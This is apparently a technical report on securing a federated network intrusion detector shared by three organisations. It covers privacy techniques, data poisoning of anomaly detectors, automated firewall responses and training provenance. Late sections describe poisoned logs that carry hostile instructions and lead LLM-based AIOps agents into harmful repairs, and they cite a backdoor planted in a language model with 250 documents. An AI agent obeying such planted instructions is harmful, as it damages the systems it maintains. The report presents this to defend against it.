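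The protocol must handle participants dropping out. If the electricity company's connection breaks after the masks are agreed, the other two messages sum to 14 instead of 7, because the masks 4 and 3 no longer cancel. The remaining participants can reveal those two masks to correct the total. But a dishonest aggregator could pretend that the company had dropped out, learn the masks and use them to unmask the message it had received (2 + 4 + 3 = 9). Protocols can prevent this by having each participant add its own extra mask. The others then help to remove either that mask or the participant's pairwise masks, but never both.

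An aggregator can also cheat by sending different weights to different participants. If it gives the university and the electricity company weights that produce zero gradients, the sum of the updates is the hospital's update. Before training, the participants can detect this by comparing hashes of the weights they received.

Secure aggregation hides less when there are few participants. The university can subtract its own 5 from the total of 16 and learn that the other two updates sum to 11. If the university and the electricity company share their numbers, they can work out the hospital's update even if the masks are secure. The sum may also be open to attack. If each organisation takes one step on a batch of 40 records, the combined gradient has the same form as the gradient of one batch of 120. The subtraction attack recovered 94.7% of photographs from batches of 128. Used on the combined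 gradient, it would not reveal which organisation each record came from. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi cite work showing that secure aggregation alone does not stop membership inference.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer about a record from a released result, however clever the attack. The usual method is to limit each record's influence on training and add random noise. Formally, a randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

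Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible results. In other words, replacing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ.

When δ is zero, the definition puts a ceiling on the attacker's success in the guessing game, equal to e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | Largest possible share of correct guesses |
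|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

A product with ε = 8 can truthfully claim to be differentially private, although its formal guarantee alone would allow an attacker to succeed almost every time. Real attacks may succeed much less often, but that protection comes from the attacker's limitations rather than the guarantee.

The allowance δ must also be small. A program that published each record in full with probability 0.001 would satisfy δ = 0.001 and would expose about 600 of the hospital's 600,000 records. A sensible δ is therefore far below one divided by the number of records.

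A requirement has to specify what counts as one unit of data. If a patient's home address appears in 30 records, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per record weakens to ε = 3 for the patient. The hospital could instead protect all records from one address together. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilots to Production*, a study based partly on federated training at US national laboratories, note that the unit that needs protection is often a whole institution. In the style of the earlier drafts, with an invented code, the requirement could read:

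> FDP_DPT_EXT.1.1: The TSF shall ensure that all weights released during *[number]* training rounds together satisfy differential privacy with ε at most *[number]* and δ at most *[number]*, where neighbouring datasets differ in *[one record, all records from one address, or one participant's entire dataset]*.

The limit has to cover all the rounds together because each release leaks a little more. By the simplest calculation, 40 rounds with ε = 1 each add up to ε = 40, though more careful accounting can give a lower total.

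### What the noise costs

How much the noise distorts the average depends heavily on the unit being protected. Suppose the three organisations want to hide each participant's entire contribution to a single weight, and they limit every change to between −0.1 and +0.1. Replacing one participant can alter the sum by up to 0.2. A standard method for ε = 1 adds noise to the sum from a Laplace distribution with scale 0.2, which has a standard deviation of about 0.28. Divided by three, the noise in the average is about 0.094. The honest changes in the first worked example were +0.10, +0.05 and −0.05, so their unweighted average was 0.033 and the typical noise would be nearly three times as large. With 1,000 participants, the same noise would typically shift the average by only about 0.0003.

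Protecting single records requires much less noise. If the hospital limits each record's gradient to between −1 and +1 and averages 600,000 of them, replacing one record changes the average by at most 0.0000033. Very little noise can hide that change in one weight for one round, but real models need more because they have many weights and train for many rounds. Protecting single records would not hide facts about the organisation as a whole, such as the type of control equipment the electricity company uses.

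Limiting each record's influence is likely to reduce detection of rare attacks the most. If only 40 records show a certain attack, the limit also restricts what the detector can learn from all 40 together. Overall accuracy might barely change while the detector misses most attacks of that kind, so the organisations should measure the loss in detection separately for each type of attack. The limit also helps against poisoning, because it restricts the influence of any single poisoned record.

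Kotevska and colleagues confirm that differential privacy can substantially reduce a model's usefulness. Researchers have proposed ways to lessen this loss, but so far have demonstrated them in controlled settings, not on the largest deployed systems.

The organisations also have to decide who adds the noise. If the aggregator adds it, the participants must trust the aggregator with the sum of their updates. Or each participant can add a share of the noise before masking its update. The hospital would then rely on the others not to collude, because two colluding participants know their own shares and can subtract them.

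### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. To add up model updates, the server only needs a scheme in which combining two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of the original numbers. Some schemes do this by putting the numbers in exponents, because multiplying powers of the same base adds their exponents (2³ × 2⁴ = 2⁷). Anyone with the decryption key can read everything encrypted under it, so the server must not have the key.

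Unlike adding noise, homomorphic encryption does not make the model less accurate, but it can be slow. Soomro and colleagues measured 0.098 seconds for one encryption with a 2,048-bit key. At that speed, encrypting a million weights one by one would take about 27 hours per round. Truong, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Preservation in Federated Learning*, considered homomorphic encryption impractical for large-scale training. Packing many weights into one ciphertext or sending fewer weights reduces the time needed.

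### Hiding updates and checking them

An aggregator that sees only masked updates cannot identify and reject a bad one. The masked messages 13, 1 and 2 have a median of 2, whereas the median of the real updates is 5. If the electricity company changed its update from 9 to −900, its masked message would look as random as before. The aggregator would see a strange total but could not tell which update caused it.

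With many participants, the aggregator can balance confidentiality against integrity by collecting a separate sum from each of several small groups and taking the median of those sums. For example, thirty organisations could form five groups of six. Three organisations are too few, because each group would have only one member.

Another option is for each participant to prove that its update lies within set bounds without revealing the update. Suppose the allowed values are the whole numbers from 0 to 15 and the participant wants to send 9. It writes 9 in binary as 1001 and makes a cryptographic commitment to each digit, which the aggregator cannot read and the participant cannot change later. The participant then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that each committed digit is 0 or 1 without revealing anything else. Four binary digits cannot represent a number above 15, so the committed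 number must be within the bounds. The participant must also prove that its masked message contains the same number, because otherwise it could commit to 9 and send −900.

This would enforce the drafted import rule on hidden updates. It would stop the update of −5.25, but not repeated small pushes or honest training on flipped labels. The proof takes more computation as the number of weights grows.

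Participants could in principle use secure multi-party computation to calculate the median jointly while keeping their updates hidden. Truong and colleagues warn that most such protocols add considerable overhead. The result would still have the weaknesses of the median.

### Auditing encrypted updates with SecureDyn-FL

SecureDyn-FL is an intrusion detection system for networks of connected devices that aims to both hide and check model updates. Each participant trains its model, removes the less important changes, then rounds and encrypts the rest. A central auditor sorts the encrypted updates into clusters and measures how far each lies from the centre of its cluster, relative to the cluster's normal spread. It also compares this distance with the participant's distance in the previous round. Depending on the results, the auditor accepts the update, reduces its influence or rejects it.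 The server then combines the remaining updates.

Soomro and colleagues tested the system with 20 simulated participants on traffic from devices infected with real malware. The table below covers the setting in which half of the participants had only benign traffic and the other half had only malicious traffic. Each cell gives the detector's accuracy, then the attack's success rate.

| Attack on the training | Plain averaging | FLTrust | SecureDyn-FL |
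|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| "Attack" labels changed to "benign" | 92.6%, 13.7% | 75.1%, 61.3% | 98.1%, 7.4% |
| Enlarged updates | 46.4%, 50.9% | 46.4%, 51.7% | 98.2%, 3.4% |
| Identical malicious models | 46.0%, 52.7% | 98.6%, 1.0% | 99.0%, 4.1% |

SecureDyn-FL did well against all three attacks, although FLTrust had a lower attack success rate against identical malicious models. FLTrust's failure against enlarged updates is surprising, because it scales every update to the same length. Its settings or root data may have been a poor fit for this test, so the results are weaker evidence against FLTrust than they appear.

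Soomro and colleagues measured how closely reconstructed inputs matched the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity fell from 0.78 with plain averaging to 0.07 with SecureDyn-FL. The accuracy of membership inference fell from 82% to 51%, close to random guessing. Any sound encryption should give such results against a server without the key. But participants still receive a readable model, and encrypting the updates does not remove what that model has memorised, so participants may be able to infer membership with more than 51% accuracy.

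The larger problem is that Soomro and colleagues assume the auditor is trustworthy. In their protocol, the auditor generates each participant's public and private keys. If it keeps the private keys, it can read every update, and the hospital has only moved its trust from the aggregator to the auditor. They also write that no single party has complete knowledge of the keys, which is hard to reconcile with the auditor generating them.

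It is also unclear how the audit works on encrypted data. Measuring the distances requires multiplying parts of an update by one another, but the encryption scheme that Soomro and colleagues describe in detail supports adding encrypted numbers, not multiplying them. They also mention a different scheme, CKKS, in their overview. CKKS supports multiplication, but they don't explain how the auditor calculates or reads the distances with either scheme. A laboratory would need this explanation to evaluate the claim, because an auditor that decrypts the updates first could read the data that the encryption is meant to hide.

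The tests also exclude attackers who adapt to the audit, participants who collude with one another, and a server that colludes with a participant. At most half of the participants may be malicious. The check for changes between rounds might not catch an attacker who sends a slightly harmful update from the first round onwards, because that attacker's updates would change little. The three organisations would also have only three updates per round, which is too few to estimate the normal spread.

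### What an attack can test and what needs a proof

An evaluator who extracts a secret has shown that a product fails, but extracting nothing doesn't show that the product is secure, because the attack may have been too weak.

| Claim | What an evaluator can try | What needs a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody without the key can read the updates | Search disks and recorded traffic for known values | The strength of the encryption |
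| The aggregator learns only the sum | Falsely report a participant as missing, or send participants different weights | That the masked messages reveal nothing more |
| Every update is within the bounds | Submit a larger update with an altered or reused proof | That nobody can construct a false proof |
| Training satisfies ε = 1 | Play the guessing game many times | That no attack can exceed the limit |
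| Nobody can reconstruct a record | Run named attacks on named batch sizes | A general guarantee, if one is possible |

The proofs cover the mathematical design, so the evaluator also has to check that the software follows it. For differential privacy, this means checking how the program limits each record's influence, how much noise it adds, where its random numbers come from and how it totals ε over the rounds. A program that reused the same noise in two rounds would break the guarantee even though the proof was correct.

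The guessing game is a good way to catch such mistakes. Suppose a vendor claims ε = 1 with a negligible δ. The evaluator trains 1,000 detectors, adding A or B at random each time, and guesses correctly for 800 of them. The claim allows a success rate of at most 73.1%, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. A success rate of 80% corresponds to an ε of at least ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39, so the claim is false. A result of 600 correct guesses would be consistent with ε = 1 but would not confirm it, since a better attack might succeed more often. Training 1,000 detectors may also take too much compute for a large model.

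Claims about reconstruction are the hardest to test fairly, because small technical choices can change the result. When Valadi and colleagues attacked one object-detection model in an artificial setting, they recovered a faint but visible image using double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. In single precision, which keeps about seven, the same attack produced a uniform image. A laboratory testing in single precision would therefore have passed a model that leaks. The test specification should fix the numerical precision as well as the attack, the batch size and the number of local training steps. Kotevska and colleagues report that nobody has yet validated a method for measuring the remaining leakage from shared weights in the largest multi-site deployments.

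## Effects on anomaly detection and automated responses

Tampering with records, labels or updates causes harm when the trained detector scores live traffic. The detector may miss an attack or raise an alarm about a harmless connection. In the running example, the firewall acts on every alarm without human review.

### How a detector learns what is normal

The shared detector learns from examples of both attacks and benign traffic. An anomaly detector learns only what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic differs enough from it. It can therefore catch attacks nobody has seen before, but it treats whatever is in its training data as normal.

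A very simple anomaly detector for the hospital could count the requests that reach the appointment website each minute. Normal traffic has a mean of 100 requests and a standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, of 10. A common rule puts the alarm threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations:

100 + 3 × 10 = 130

If the counts follow a bell curve, only about one normal minute in 740 exceeds 130.

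Now let a tenth of the training minutes come from an attacker, whose traffic centres on 200 with the same standard deviation. The mean rises to 110. The standard deviation rises much more, because it now includes the gap between the two groups:

√(10² + 0.9 × 0.1 × 100²) = √1,000 ≈ 31.6

The new threshold is 110 + 3 × 31.6 ≈ 205, so traffic at 200 raises no alarm. The threshold rose by about 75 points, 10 from the higher mean and the rest from the wider spread.

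As with model updates, the median is hard to shift unless the attacker supplies more than half of the data. The hospital could replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median (multiplied by 1.48 to match the standard deviation on clean data). The same poisoned data would then raise the threshold only to about 136.

Tampering can also lower the threshold. If someone deletes the busiest and quietest minutes from the training data and the standard deviation falls to 8, the threshold falls to 124. Ordinary traffic then causes about six times as many false alarms.

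### Raising the threshold slowly

Some systems discard flagged data before retraining. A sudden jump to 200 would then fail, because the detector would flag the attacker's traffic and exclude it from the next training set. But the attacker can stay just below the current threshold each week and let retraining raise it. If the attacker accounts for a tenth of the minutes and each model learns only from the previous week, the threshold goes from 130 to 142, then 152, then 160, and passes 200 at the eleventh retraining.

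If the attacker's share of the minutes is a twentieth instead of a tenth, the same method stalls at about 142, however long the attack continues. This is a good reason to cap the share of training data that outsiders can generate. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives mathematical limits on poisoning for a related detector that measures how far new data lies from the centre of past data.

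*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), an early study of poisoning in network anomaly detection, called this tactic "Boiling Frog". It examined a detector that watches the traffic volume on every link of a large backbone network. Volumes on different links normally rise and fall together, so a few patterns describe most of the variation. The detector finds these patterns with a statistical method called principal component analysis (PCA). It then subtracts them from each new measurement and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large.

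An attacker who plans to flood a victim through a network monitored by a PCA-based anomaly detector can first send junk traffic of varying volume along the same route. PCA finds the directions in which traffic varies most, so the detector comes to treat variation along that route as normal. When the flood arrives, the detector subtracts much of it as normal traffic.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, an earlier short paper by the same group (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), describes the tactic and gives results for traffic from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of floods. When the attacker added an average of 4% to the traffic on the chosen route for one week, the detector missed 8%, and with 10% extra it missed 24%. In the slow version, the attacker increased the volume by 5% each week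 for three weeks, after which the detector missed half of the floods.

The better of the two methods in that paper adds more junk traffic when the route is already busy, so the attacker needs to know the current volume on only one link. Finding more patterns with PCA did not help the defenders. Like the median threshold above, the defence in *Antidote* relies on medians. It finds patterns using a median-based measure of spread, and it also sets the alarm threshold differently. Rubinstein and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the attacker's success, and that it reduced accuracy very little when nobody was poisoning the data.

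### Connected devices that poison an honest participant

In federated learning, an attacker can poison the detector without controlling any participant. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020) showed this for household devices such as cameras and weather stations. A security gateway in each home watches the devices' traffic, trains a model of how each type of device normally communicates, and sends the model to an aggregator, which averages the models it receives.

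The attacker controls some of the devices but none of the gateways. These devices mix small amounts of traffic from the Mirai malware family into their ordinary traffic. If the amount is small enough, the gateway's current model does not flag it, so the gateway trains on it as normal traffic and sends a poisoned model.

The researchers used traffic from 46 real devices. On average, malicious traffic could reach about 37% of benign traffic volume before the detector flagged it. They then simulated 100 gateways for one type of weather station. When malicious traffic was 35% of benign volume in a fifth of the homes, the joint model classified all of the attack traffic as normal. It also classified all of the benign traffic correctly, so testing it on clean data would not have revealed the problem. The attack did not fully succeed when it involved 5% of homes or fewer.

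They also tested two defences at the aggregator with a quarter of the homes affected. The first sorted the models into two clusters and discarded the smaller one. It caught the attack when malicious traffic was at 30% of the benign volume, but at 20% the attack succeeded completely within three rounds. The second defence shrank large updates and added random noise. The attack still succeeded completely after four rounds, and at the highest noise level the model wrongly flagged 5.8% of benign traffic. The clustering test stood in for several published rules, including Krum, so it does not show how each would have performed.

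This attack involves no malicious participants as they are usually counted, but a quarter of the participants in the defence tests sent poisoned updates. A requirement that the aggregator withstand "one malicious participant" should therefore also count as malicious any participant whose training traffic an attacker can influence. In the running example, that could be all three organisations, because each has a public website.

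### Outvoting a participant with flipped labels

*BRFID* reports a more reassuring result for three participants, the number in the running example. Each trained 100 decision trees on part of CICIDS2017, the collection of simulated attacks with the labelling problems described earlier. The server combined all 300 trees and classified each connection by their vote. One participant flipped a growing share of its labels.

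| Labels flipped by the attacker | Accuracy of the joint detector | Accuracy of the attacker's own trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The joint detector hardly changed because 200 clean trees outvoted 100 poisoned ones. Since the detector combines trees by voting, the experiment does not test averaging, in which the attacker's numbers enter every weight of the shared model. *BRFID* leaves that test to future work and expects averaging to do worse.

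The drop in the attacker's own accuracy could help the server identify the attacker, but only if the attacker flips many labels. An attacker who relabelled only the connections made by one attack tool would lose very little overall accuracy. In this experiment, the honest participants had seen some of every kind of attack, which may not be true of the hospital and the university.

The 84.33% figure is hard to explain. Reversing 60% of the labels at random makes most of them wrong, so a model trained on them should be wrong more often than right. The figure also comes from a single run, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone uses it to set a detection limit.

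### From a wrong score to a wrong block

A poisoned detector can miss attacks or raise false alarms. If it misses an attack, the firewall that relies on it does nothing and nobody has a reason to investigate, so the intruder may stay for months. If it raises a false alarm, the firewall blocks a legitimate user. For example, a clinic blocked from a hospital's appointment system notices at once, but the hospital may not find out until the clinic phones.

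Small changes in the false-alarm rate have large effects because most traffic is benign. If the hospital handles a million benign flows (connections) a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% means 100 wrongful blocks, and a rate of 0.1% means 1,000. That increase lowers the detector's accuracy on this traffic by only 0.09 percentage points, which would barely show in most of the accuracy figures in published experiments. A certification requirement that allowed accuracy to fall by one percentage point would allow 10,000 extra wrongful blocks a day.

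The rate also determines how much staff can trust an alarm. If the detector blocks 50 attacks a day, one block in three is correct at the lower rate and one in 21 at the higher rate. At the higher rate, staff who check a few blocks and find them all mistaken may start to ignore the rest.

Requirements should therefore set one limit for missed attacks and another for the number of wrongful blocks per day. They should also define what counts as one block, because an address shared by a university department is one entry in the firewall's list, but blocking it may cut off hundreds of people.

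### Systems that cut off devices by themselves

Korkmaz, Bicakci and Uzunay (*Closing the Loop*, 2026) built a system that removes devices from a network without human approval. Each device joins the network with a digital certificate, and a detector scores its traffic once a minute. After three anomalous scores in a row, the system disconnects the device and revokes its certificate, so the device cannot log in again until an operator reinstates it. In four tests, the system disconnected the device an average of 336 milliseconds after the alert.

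The detector caught all 24 simulated attacks, and wrongly flagged 2.92% of the benign minutes. The rule of three in a row is there to stop such errors from causing disconnections. If the errors were independent, three would coincide with a probability of

0.0292³ ≈ 0.000025,

or about once every 28 days for a device that the detector scores every minute. A hospital with 1,000 such devices would then wrongly lock out about 36 a day. The true number would probably be higher, since each score covers the last four minutes and an odd minute therefore affects several scores in a row. Korkmaz and colleagues tested one motion sensor and make no claim about other devices.

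The detector learned what normal traffic looks like from 345 one-minute steps, less than six hours in total. It sets its limits at the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of the benign measurements exceed. The highest four or so measurements therefore determine a limit, and a few minutes of unusual traffic during training could raise it considerably. The experiment did not test this, because the benign traffic came from a program that the researchers controlled.

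The listed limitations omit another danger. In the tests, a separate machine sent the attack traffic to the sensor, and the system responded by removing the sensor. Anyone who can send packets to a device might therefore be able to have it locked out, without poisoning anything. One packet per second was enough in the timing tests. Removing a compromised camera makes sense, but removing a heart monitor that someone else is flooding completes the attack. An evaluator should check which machine the response acts on as well as how quickly it acts.

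Some designers have strong reasons to automate responses without human approval. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hussain, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) surveys security for machines that future mobile networks will control, such as vehicles and surgical robots. Some of these need messages to arrive within 1 to 10 milliseconds, while sending traffic to a distant data centre for analysis takes 80 to 120 milliseconds. No person could approve a response in that time. A firewall that protects an appointment website is under much less time pressure, so the organisations can have a person decide on any response with a lasting effect.

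### When responses shape the next training data

After a response, the detectors in the systems that Hussain and colleagues describe retrain on what they observe, partly through federated learning. Perin, Rossi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* that each action changes the network, which then produces different data to learn from. This can make a detector's mistakes worse.

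Suppose a clinic opens 60 connections an hour to a hospital. The detector wrongly flags one of them, the firewall blocks the clinic's address for an hour, and the clinic's software keeps trying to connect. If the labelling program marks all refused connections as "attack", one false alarm produces about 60 wrong labels. The next model trained on those labels is more likely to block the clinic again.

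Missed attacks have the opposite effect. Because the detector raises no alarm, the record enters the next training set labelled "benign", and the new model assigns such traffic a higher probability of being safe. The household gateways poisoned their own models in this way.

Even correct blocks distort the training data. When the firewall stops an intruder at the first suspicious connection, the hospital never records what the intruder would have done next. After a year of successful blocking, the training set may contain the beginnings of many attacks but few complete ones.

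To limit these effects, the training software should never use the detector's own verdict as a label. The software can mark every record that a response affected and keep those records out of training until an analyst, or another source independent of the detector, has judged them. An evaluator can test this by triggering a block from a harmless address, sending more connections during the block, and checking that none of them is labeled as an attack in the next training set. Analysts should also check a random sample of connections that raised no alarm, because missed attacks would otherwise never get a correct label.

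### False telemetry and automated repairs

An attacker can also mislead an automated response without touching the training data. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) examines software agents that keep computer systems running. The agents use large language models to read telemetry (the logs and measurements a system produces about itself), then diagnose the problem and repair it with little human involvement.

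Outsiders can influence telemetry, since a web server logs the requests it receives. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) describes a study showing that an attacker can plant misleading log entries through such requests, and that an agent may then "repair" the system in a harmful way. In one example, the agent replaces an installed program with an older, vulnerable version.

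This attack tampers with live input and leaves the training data and the released model weights unchanged. Checking dataset hashes, label signatures and training records would therefore not detect it, and retraining would not undo it. A product could meet every training-data requirement in the earlier sections and still carry out the repair the attacker intended.

It helps to clean the telemetry before the agent reads it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a filter that takes account of the telemetry's structure blocked these attacks without harming the agents' normal work. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested a more general filter on 200 log entries with hostile instructions and 1,000 harmless ones. The filter stopped 94.5% of the hostile entries and one harmless one,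 but it raised the median time per entry from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Because 11 hostile entries still got through, the agent's powers also need limits.

### Limits on what a response may do

No requirement on training can rule out every error, so the organisations also need requirements that limit the damage when the detector is wrong. The table lists possible requirements of this kind for the shared detector.

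| Safeguard | Possible rule | Evaluator's test |
|---|---|---|
| Limited actions | The detector can only ask the firewall to block an address, and never one on a protected list | Request another action, then a block on a protected address |
| Rate limit | The firewall adds at most 20 blocks an hour, and further requests wait for a person | Trigger 30 alarms from different addresses |
| Reversibility | Every block ends after an hour, and staff can lift it sooner | Lift a block and check that the sender can connect |
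| Human approval | Only a person can extend a block or revoke a certificate | Try both from the detector's account |
| Rollback | Staff can restore an approved earlier model within ten minutes | Install a faulty model, restore the old one and compare their answers on the same traffic |

In Common Criteria terms, the first four safeguards limit the list of actions that the author fills in for automatic responses.

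Koutidis and colleagues let a language model respond to security alerts, but only by choosing from six kinds of action, such as blocking an address or stopping a program. Separate software checks the form of each request and builds the command from a template. It also limits how many actions can run at once and how soon an action can be repeated against the same target, and it records everything for later review.

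In a live test with three kinds of attack, the model proposed 41 actions. It correctly proposed 36 blocks against an attacker who was guessing passwords. Once it proposed stopping a malicious program but named the wrong target, in a format that the checking software would have rejected. The other four times, an intruder was using a valid account, and the model proposed blocking an address when it should have proposed disabling the account. Those four requests were correctly formed and on the list of allowed actions, so only a person could have caught the mistake. All 41 actions needed manual approval, and none was carried out.

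A format check also accepts any valid address, including that of the hospital's own laboratory. The protected list is meant to prevent such addresses from being blocked, but an attacker who takes over a machine on the list can attack without being blocked. The list should be short, and alarms about protected machines should go straight to a person.

Rate limits have a similar weakness. A limit of 20 blocks an hour means that a detector that would otherwise cause 1,000 wrongful blocks a day can cause at most 480. But an attacker can set off 20 alarms from decoy addresses and start the real attack once the firewall has reached its limit. The requests that wait for a person should therefore come with an urgent warning, and the evaluator should test what happens at the limit as well as below it.

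Human approval is practical only if people can keep up with the requests. If a careful decision takes two minutes, the 150 blocks a day at the lower false-alarm rate take five hours to review. The 1,050 at the higher rate take 35 hours, which is more than four people can do in a working day. Poisoning that raises the false-alarm rate can therefore overwhelm the people who are supposed to catch its effects. It is more practical for the firewall to impose short blocks automatically and for a person to approve only the lasting ones. In the system that Korkmaz and colleagues built, this would mean disconnecting a device automatically but revoking its certificate only after approval.

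Reversing an action can be harder than it looks. In testing, the researchers found that the same system's login server kept accepting a revoked certificate until someone restarted it, because reloading its settings did not update the list of revoked certificates in memory. Reinstating a certificate may well need the same restart, so an evaluator should check that the device can connect again rather than rely on a message that the change succeeded.

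*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying such safeguards to how much authority a system has. A system that only reads logs needs few of them, while one that changes a live network needs independent checks, limits on its actions, gradual rollout, a way to undo changes and an audit trail. In the survey, the evidence is fairly strong for systems that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less complete for systems that act by themselves. A buyer should therefore ask for test results from the mode in which the product will run, since good diagnoses under supervision are weak evidence that a system will block traffic correctly without it.

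### Going back to a trusted model

Of the five safeguards, only rollback repairs the detector, and it works only if staff notice the problem and know which model to restore. Slow poisoning makes both difficult. In the example of the gradually rising threshold, no retraining raised the threshold by more than 10%, so a check against the previous model would have accepted all eleven steps. A check that allowed a rise of up to 20% over the model staff originally approved would have rejected the third step, when the threshold reached 160.

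Legitimate traffic also changes, so the organisations will have to approve a new reference model from time to time. A person should review what changed before approving it, because updating the reference automatically would bring back the original problem.

Operators can also use a drift detector, a second program that warns them when live data no longer resembles the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attacks on the drift detectors that accompany malware classifiers. Drift detectors and classifiers have different purposes and use different techniques, so an organisation cannot assume that a defence for one protects the other. The data that a drift detector learns from needs the same protection as the main training set.

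If the poisoning began in the summer, restoring last week's weights will not remove it. The hospital has to keep older models, each with its own alarm threshold and data-preparation settings, because old weights with a new threshold can behave quite differently from the model that staff approved. It also has to remove the poisoned records before retraining. While staff investigate, the firewall can fall back on fixed rules for known attacks, but it will miss new attacks during that time. The restored model will not recognise anything that appeared after its training ended, so staff need a reliable record of which data went into each model to avoid going back further than necessary.

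## Evidence of which data and code produced a model

Staff who want to restore a detector to a version from before an attack need to know which records each version learned from. They can't determine this from the weights, so the organisation that trained the model has to supply separate evidence. It can sign a record of the data and code, let someone repeat the training, attach a cryptographic proof, or train on hardware that reports which program it ran.

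### Signed records of data and models

Many software suppliers publish a bill of materials, which lists a program's components. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to AI systems. Each dataset has an entry with its hash, source, licence and time of access. The training code, settings and finished weights have signed entries too, and links between the entries let a reader trace a model back to its data and code. Developers more commonly describe their data in model cards, short documents that accompany a model. Safronov and colleagues object that developers write these cards themselves and that nothing in them ties the description to the files.

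In the running example, the hospital would sign one entry for its labelled traffic file and another for the list of attack patterns its labelling program used. If it discovers in November that an attacker poisoned the summer's traffic, it can look up every model trained on that file. If someone reports a vulnerability in a training library, the hospital can also look up the models it trained with that library.

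Safronov and colleagues include data poisoning among the problems their format helps to detect. The check compares a dataset's current hash with the signed one, so it detects edits an attacker makes after the hospital signs the file. It misses poison that was already in the file when it was signed, such as the harmless requests an attacker sent all summer. The researchers caution that "trusted" does not mean "secure", because the format relies on honest data providers and signers.

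The link between the data and the weights is the weakest part of such a record. Anyone can hash a dataset and a set of weights, but no calculation on the two hashes can show whether the weights were trained on that dataset, so a reader has to trust the signer. A criminal who controls the electricity company's training server could sign an entry for the clean file, train on a different file and sign the resulting weights, and every hash would still match.

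If someone later finds that a dataset was poisoned, its owner has to withdraw the signed entry and every entry that depends on it. Safronov and colleagues leave the procedure for this to future work. They also suggest signing only a sample of the blocks in very large datasets, but if the sample covers a tenth of the blocks, a change to a single record has a 90% chance of going undetected. The three organisations can avoid this problem by hashing all their data, because a computer can hash a million traffic records within seconds.

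### Repeating the training

An evaluator can test the link between data and weights by running the training again. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) describes a method for doing this, developed at the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. The method uses a hash tree, which condenses a long list into one hash.

With four items, a computer hashes each item, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results together to get the root. Changing any item changes the root. To show that the third item belongs to the tree, the hospital reveals that item, the hash of the fourth and the combined hash of the first two. The evaluator can then recompute the root. For a list of 2,500 items, revealing 12 hashes along with the item is enough.

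The complete check works as follows:

1. The hospital lists the model's structure and starting weights, the training method and settings, the random seeds, a hash of every training record and the order in which training used the records.
2. It builds a hash tree from this list and signs the root.
3. The evaluator checks the signature, recomputes the root and confirms that the training records match their hashes.
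4. The evaluator repeats the training from the starting weights and compares the result with the delivered model.

Each hashed record should include its label. If a hospital declared the correct label but trained the one-weight detector on a flipped label, it would deliver a weight of 0.4, and the evaluator would get 0.6.

The complete check needs as much computing as the original training, and the evaluator needs access to all of the data. Berghoff therefore adds a partial check. During training, the hospital saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and anything else needed to resume from that point. The training between two checkpoints is called a transition. After the hospital has signed the root, the evaluator picks some transitions at random, repeats only those and sees only the records they used. The hospital must not know beforehand which transitions will be picked, or it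 could cheat in the others without risk of detection.

If a of the m transitions are false and the evaluator checks v of them, the chance that the fraud escapes is approximately

(1 − a/m)ᵛ.

If 5 of 2,500 transitions are false and 50 are checked at random, the chance that the check misses all the false ones is 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%. The table shows the chance of catching the fraud in other cases.

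| False transitions among 2,500 | 50 checked (2%) | 500 checked (20%) | 1,127 checked (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 10% | 67% | 95% |
| 50 | 64% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

As with labels, random sampling catches widespread cheating but is likely to miss a few false entries. Berghoff points out that an attacker limited to a few transitions can use only a few poisoned samples, which may be too few to work. Souly and colleagues later showed that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, which weakens this argument. If each transition has 100 training steps of 64 records, five false transitions have room for 32,000 undeclared records.

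An attacker can also lie about the number of steps. The hospital's server might record that a transition took 100 steps when it took 10,000, most of them on poisoned data. The evaluator can detect this only by repeating that transition, so a single false entry can hide a large amount of training on poisoned data. The evaluator could prioritise repeating transitions with unusually large weight changes, but the attacker can falsify the weights at neighbouring checkpoints to spread the change over several transitions. The formula above then once more gives the attacker's chance of escaping detection.

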